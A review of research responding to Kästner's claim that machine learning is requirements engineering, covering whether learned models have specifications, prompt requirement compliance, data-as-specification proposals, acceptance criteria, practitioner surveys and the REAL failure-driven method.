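In 41.1 percent of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. The share was 70.7 percent for requirements about format but 22.9 percent for those that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about the weather. When developers released a new version of a model, large drops in compliance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update of OpenAI's GPT-4o made it 48 percent less likely to produce text that readers could skim.

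Stating every requirement in the prompt did not solve the problem. Models met 98.7 percent of requirements when each was stated alone, but with 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0 percent and the smaller Llama 3.3 met 79.7 percent. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well handle long lists better. Following instructions better would still leave conflicts between requirements. The researchers found, for example, that making a product description easy to skim conflicted with other rules about its format.

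A prompt gives people something to check a single answer against. If it tells the model to mention visas and the answer omits them, the answer is wrong by a written standard, which most disputed scans lack. Kästner's claim that there is no specification therefore needs qualifying for prompted models. But the prompt is still partial, since many different itineraries would satisfy it, and unlike an ordinary specification, it is also the input that produces the behaviour. Yang and colleagues found they could improve results by deleting requirements that a model already met by default, which shortened the prompts by more than 40 percent. The prompt that works best may thus be an incomplete record of what the developers want. The researchers recommend keeping the full list of requirements separately and checking outputs against all of it whenever the prompt or the model changes.

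## How have software engineers used the argument, and where do they disagree?

Authors who cite Kästner's essay mostly use one idea from it, that a trained model is a kind of specification, to introduce their own work. They seldom discuss his claim that a model cannot be correct or buggy. A brief search found no publication that criticises the essay directly. Other authors disagree with Kästner's position in that they think a learned model can have a specification, though some of them wrote before him or do not mention him.

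### What readers took from the essay

The students El-Soufi and Fleischmann summarised the essay on three slides when they presented it at TU Darmstadt in June 2020. They explained that if the implementation is correct but the result is wrong, the team may have the wrong model. They also concluded from the comparison with requirements engineering that a team needs representative data, may have to give up features to comply with privacy law even if users want them, and often learns something useful from finding that a model does not fit.

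Three later papers cite the essay, but none tests its argument. They share authors at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, so they are not independent endorsements. *A Catalogue of Concerns for Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and Lopes, 2022) gives the essay one sentence of background, then lists 45 matters for a team to discuss, such as how long a prediction may take and who is responsible for unexpected results. Eight practitioners commented on the list. In 2023 Villamizar and colleagues extended it to 59 matters and cited the essay to support their view that requirements engineers should deal with validation problems. A survey by Alves and colleagues also cites the essay as background.

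Villamizar and colleagues even depart from Kästner's argument in the 2022 paper. Right after calling a model a specification, they write that most models lack requirements specifications because requirements practices for machine learning are poorly defined. Kästner argues that specifications are missing because developers turn to machine learning when nobody can write the rules. Better practices could supply the missing specifications if poor practices are to blame, but only partial ones if Kästner is right. The list of 45 matters is compatible with both explanations, since no item on it requires a team to state the right output for every input.

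### Whether data can be the specification

A year before the essay, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae proposed in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) treating test data as a model's requirements specification and training data as its design specification. All three worked at DENSO, a Japanese maker of car parts, and wanted machine learning to fit the process of requirements, design and verification that engineers follow for safety-critical systems.

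Teams usually split one body of data into training and test data, so the two resemble each other but may not resemble the roads where the car will drive. Kuwajima and colleagues propose that the developer and the customer first agree on the conditions, then collect test data to match. In their example, 40 percent of the data come from fine days, 30 percent from fine nights, 20 percent from rainy days and 10 percent from rainy nights. Each condition has its own targets. On fine days the model must recognise 90 percent of pedestrians, because many are about, and 80 percent of vehicles. On fine nights it must recognise 85 percent of each.

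Such a document would give the customer something to check. It would also help engineers notice later when traffic had changed and the test data no longer represented it.

Kuwajima and colleagues took the same view of the state of machine learning at the time as Kästner later did. They reviewed 366 quality measures from SQuaRE, an international standard for systems and software. One they could not measure for a learned model was the number of incorrect functions, because nobody can define the functions precisely. Pedestrians, for example, may be young or old and may carry bags or umbrellas.

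Their proposal therefore differs from Kästner's view mainly in its use of the word "specification". The agreed conditions let the customer collect new images and repeat the test. But the document is still a partial specification, because a 90 percent target does not determine which pedestrians the model may miss.

Kästner could add that choosing the conditions is a matter of validation and that people often choose badly. A requirements lecture in the CMU course describes complaints that IBM's Watson recommended treatments unavailable where the patients lived. Test cases from a hospital that offered those treatments would not have revealed the problem.

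Authors also disagree about whether training data are part of the specification. Daniel Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, briefly discusses the essay in his report *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* and takes it to imply that training data become part of the specification. In Kästner's book, however, the data correspond to a requirements engineer's interviews, and the model corresponds to the specification.

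The disagreement about where the fault lies makes little practical difference. For the fall detector trained on data from one network of senior homes, Berry would find the fault in the specification, Kuwajima and colleagues in the design, and Kästner in the research that preceded the specification, but all of them would tell the team to collect data from more homes.

### Rules that people know before training

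Some rules do not have to be learned from data. A traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and a patient's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within five. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, argue that teams should write such rules down before they collect data and take them into account at every later stage. In Kästner's terms, these rules are partial specifications, and many are strict invariants.

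An example from driving shows what happens when teams leave the rules out. Researchers wrote 243 rules about which of 41 labels can apply together to an object in a video, and trained six models to label the objects. A model assigns a label when its score for that label exceeds a threshold. Whatever threshold the researchers chose, at least 89 percent of the predictions broke at least one rule. Even the training data broke some of the rules, for instance by marking a vehicle as both incoming and outgoing.

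For diabetes, Giunchiglia and colleagues used records from UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people. They trained separate models to predict each patient's risk over one year, two years and so on up to ten. With logistic regression and random forests, about 20 percent of patients received predictions in which the risk fell at least once as the period grew longer. With neural networks and XGBoost, more than 99 percent did. The random forests had the fewest violations but were the least accurate at predicting five-year risk, so choosing the most accurate model would not have prevented the violations.

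Giunchiglia and colleagues speak of "bugs" in models, which Kästner advises against. The word seems right when a model breaks these rules, as it did for the lender's ban on using gender, because a prediction that a light is both red and green is wrong whatever colour the light is.

The rules are consistent with Kästner's claim that a full specification is missing, because a model that called every traffic light red would satisfy the rule about colours and still be wrong. Giunchiglia and colleagues also accept that a team cannot expect to know all its requirements in advance.

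The examples are a bigger problem for Kästner's comparison between training and requirements engineering. A requirements engineer who had interviewed a few drivers would be unlikely to write a specification that allowed a light to be red and green at once. The training algorithms had many examples of traffic lights and still produced models that allowed it. So if training is a way of finding out what is needed, it can miss things that everybody already knows.

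Engineers can build some rules into the structure of a neural network so that the network cannot break them. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues propose another way to use existing knowledge, by having requirements engineers describe causes and effects in the domain before the team designs the system. Kästner could welcome both methods, since he encourages teams to test models against partial specifications.

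### Whether acceptance criteria are a specification

Berry asks for the specification that Kästner says is missing, one that a team could use to decide whether a learned program does its task correctly. Berry agrees that nobody can write a formal rule that picks out all and only the images with a stop sign. Berry instead proposes a specification with three parts: the measures a team uses to evaluate the program, the acceptable values of those measures, and the facts about the program's use that justify those values.

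In Berry's example, a program searches 1,000 images, of which 200 show a stop sign. It returns 400 images, of which 190 show one. Two common measures describe the result:

- Recall, the share of stop-sign images that the program found, is 190 / 200 = 95 percent.
- Precision, the share of returned images that really show a stop sign, is 190 / 400 = 47.5 percent.

If people want the images as training data for another program and check the output by hand, they can discard the 210 false alarms, and they have only 400 images to look through instead of 1,000. In a self-driving car, nobody has time to check, so the car would often brake for no reason and other drivers might run into it. Berry includes the use in the specification because the same figures can be acceptable in one use and dangerous in another.

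Berry suggests requiring a program to do at least as well as people, and guesses that people achieve about 99 percent on both measures. By that standard the program would fail even at collecting training data, because checking its output cannot recover the ten stop signs it missed. This verdict depends on the 99 percent figure, which Berry says still needs testing.

Berry expresses all this with a classical requirements engineering formula, D, S ⊢ R, which is Kästner's ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ in other symbols. Here the requirement is to find stop signs as well as a person would, the specification contains the measures and their acceptable values, and one assumption is that the training data represent the real world. Logic alone cannot show that the formula holds, because somebody has to observe whether the assumptions are true. Berry also expects that teams will need judgement, for example when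 a program narrowly misses one threshold but beats all the others.

Kästner could accept almost all of this and treat Berry's thresholds as a partial specification, like the hospital's contract. They would still disagree about the trained model, which Berry considers an implementation and Kästner a specification. Berry's view is more useful to a team building a model for somebody else, because it gives the team a target.

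Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at CMU's Software Engineering Institute, are mainly concerned with that situation in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*. Their quality model is a list of properties that a team should consider and test. They collected 163 properties from international standards and earlier studies, removed duplicates, and kept those that a developer can test without the rest of the system. The final list has 30 properties, including "functional correctness", which a component has if it meets "system-derived correctness or model performance requirements".

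Lewis and colleagues cite Kästner's book for its recommendations on what to test. They do not discuss his objection to the word "correct", although two of them have written papers with him. Their own approach is well justified, because the people who build a model need requirements they can test by themselves. A model's fit depends on the system around it, but its builders often belong to another team or company and cannot see that system.

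Kästner could accept the definition and still object to the name "functional correctness". If the system's owners ask for 95 percent recall, a cancer model can be "functionally correct" while missing one cancer in 20. The people who wrote the requirement will understand this, but a hospital manager who reads only that the model passed its functional correctness test may not.

### What teams write down in practice

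Kästner helped study how teams divide this work. Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, most of them outside the largest technology companies, for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021). Thirteen organisations built a model first and a product around it later, 13 started with the product, and two worked on both at once.

The people who built the models often received only vague goals, sometimes just data and an instruction to predict something accurately. One complained of not always having a specification of the data or of "what they want the model to do". The requirements they received rarely went beyond accuracy, privacy and data security, and only two interviewees from model teams had received any about fairness. Many found it hard to decide when a model was good enough. One interviewee's project manager wanted to promise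 customers no false positives.

These interviews fit Kästner's account, but they do not show that the missing specifications were impossible to write. Somebody could have given the teams much of the information they lacked, such as how fast the model had to be. One team could not tell which data were relevant because nobody had made clear where the model would be used. Nahar and colleagues recommend documenting requirements more formally. The vagueness therefore came partly from poor communication, which better habits could improve, as Villamizar and colleagues suggest.

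The survey by Alves and colleagues covered more people in less depth. Between January and April 2022, 188 practitioners in 25 countries completed it. They could choose several answers when asked how their projects recorded requirements:

| How projects recorded requirements | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Notebooks (documents that combine code, results and notes) | 37% |
| User stories (short descriptions of what a user wants to do) | 36% |
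| Lists of requirements | 30% |
| Prototypes | 24% |
| Not at all | 17% |

Project leaders and data scientists usually handled the requirements, and only 11 percent of respondents said that requirements engineers did. If machine learning is requirements engineering, as Kästner claims in his title, people with other job titles were doing most of it.

Alves and colleagues' respondents found managing customers' expectations the hardest part (67 percent), followed by aligning requirements with data (57 percent). The respondents were recruited through partner companies and social media, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Alves and colleagues found that the underlying problems resembled those of ordinary software projects, so many of these teams would probably have struggled with requirements even without a learned model in their products.

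Both studies describe practice before chatbots came into wide use, and newer evidence is more limited. In August and September 2025, Lewis and colleagues surveyed 22 people from organisations that included a research institute and a large industrial company. The participants gave 128 answers about which properties of models they test. About 19 percent concerned accuracy and similar measures, while latency (the time a model takes to respond) and bias each made up about 6 percent.

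Lewis and colleagues conclude that testing still focuses overwhelmingly on accuracy, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Nineteen percent of the 128 answers is about 24, or roughly one per participant out of almost six each. The question also asked what participants "should" test, so the answers mix what they do test with what they think they should.

In *From Business Problems to AI Solutions*, Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 approaches and found that translating a business problem into a machine-learning task is still among the least supported steps.

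### Using failures to revise requirements

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, propose a method called REAL that starts from a system's failures. REAL keeps the classical formula but treats the specification of a learned system as incomplete, because much of the system's behaviour comes from data.

Engineers first describe the situations the system may meet, such as different pedestrians, clothing and weather. A program then generates scenarios and runs them in a simulator, favouring those in which the system violates a requirement. The engineers set aside scenarios outside the intended conditions, such as extreme fog, and group the remaining failures by cause. They can then change the system, the requirement or the assumptions about the world, and test again.

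Bennaceur and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that brakes when a learned detector reports a pedestrian. The detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. The researchers compared several remedies:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Use a larger detector | Detection score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
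| Train further on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the failing scenarios fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
| Train further on 50 labelled failures | Hardly any improvement |
| Brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

The gentle braking did not change the detector's uncertainty about children, yet the car hit far fewer of them. This supports Kästner's view that a model's fit depends on the system that uses it. REAL treats a single collision as a failure that needs explaining, whereas Kästner tolerates single wrong predictions. The two positions are compatible because the requirement to avoid collisions applies to the whole car. Engineers can recognise a collision as a failure without any specification of what a pedestrian looks like.

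The evidence for REAL itself is limited. It was tested in a simulator with one learned component, and some comparisons used only a few runs. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not separate the method's benefit from the benefit of standard remedies such as further training. An engineer who noticed that the detector missed children might have collected more images of children without REAL.

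Their explanation for the larger detector's late braking, that it calculates more slowly, is also doubtful. It took only 1.6 milliseconds longer per image, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about two centimetres in that time.

Changing the requirement or the assumptions can make the formula true without making anybody safer. If a team declares that its car is not meant for fog, collisions in fog no longer count against the system. REAL leaves such decisions to people. The researchers excluded extreme fog but counted failures in moderate fog, because a car could plausibly encounter it on the road.
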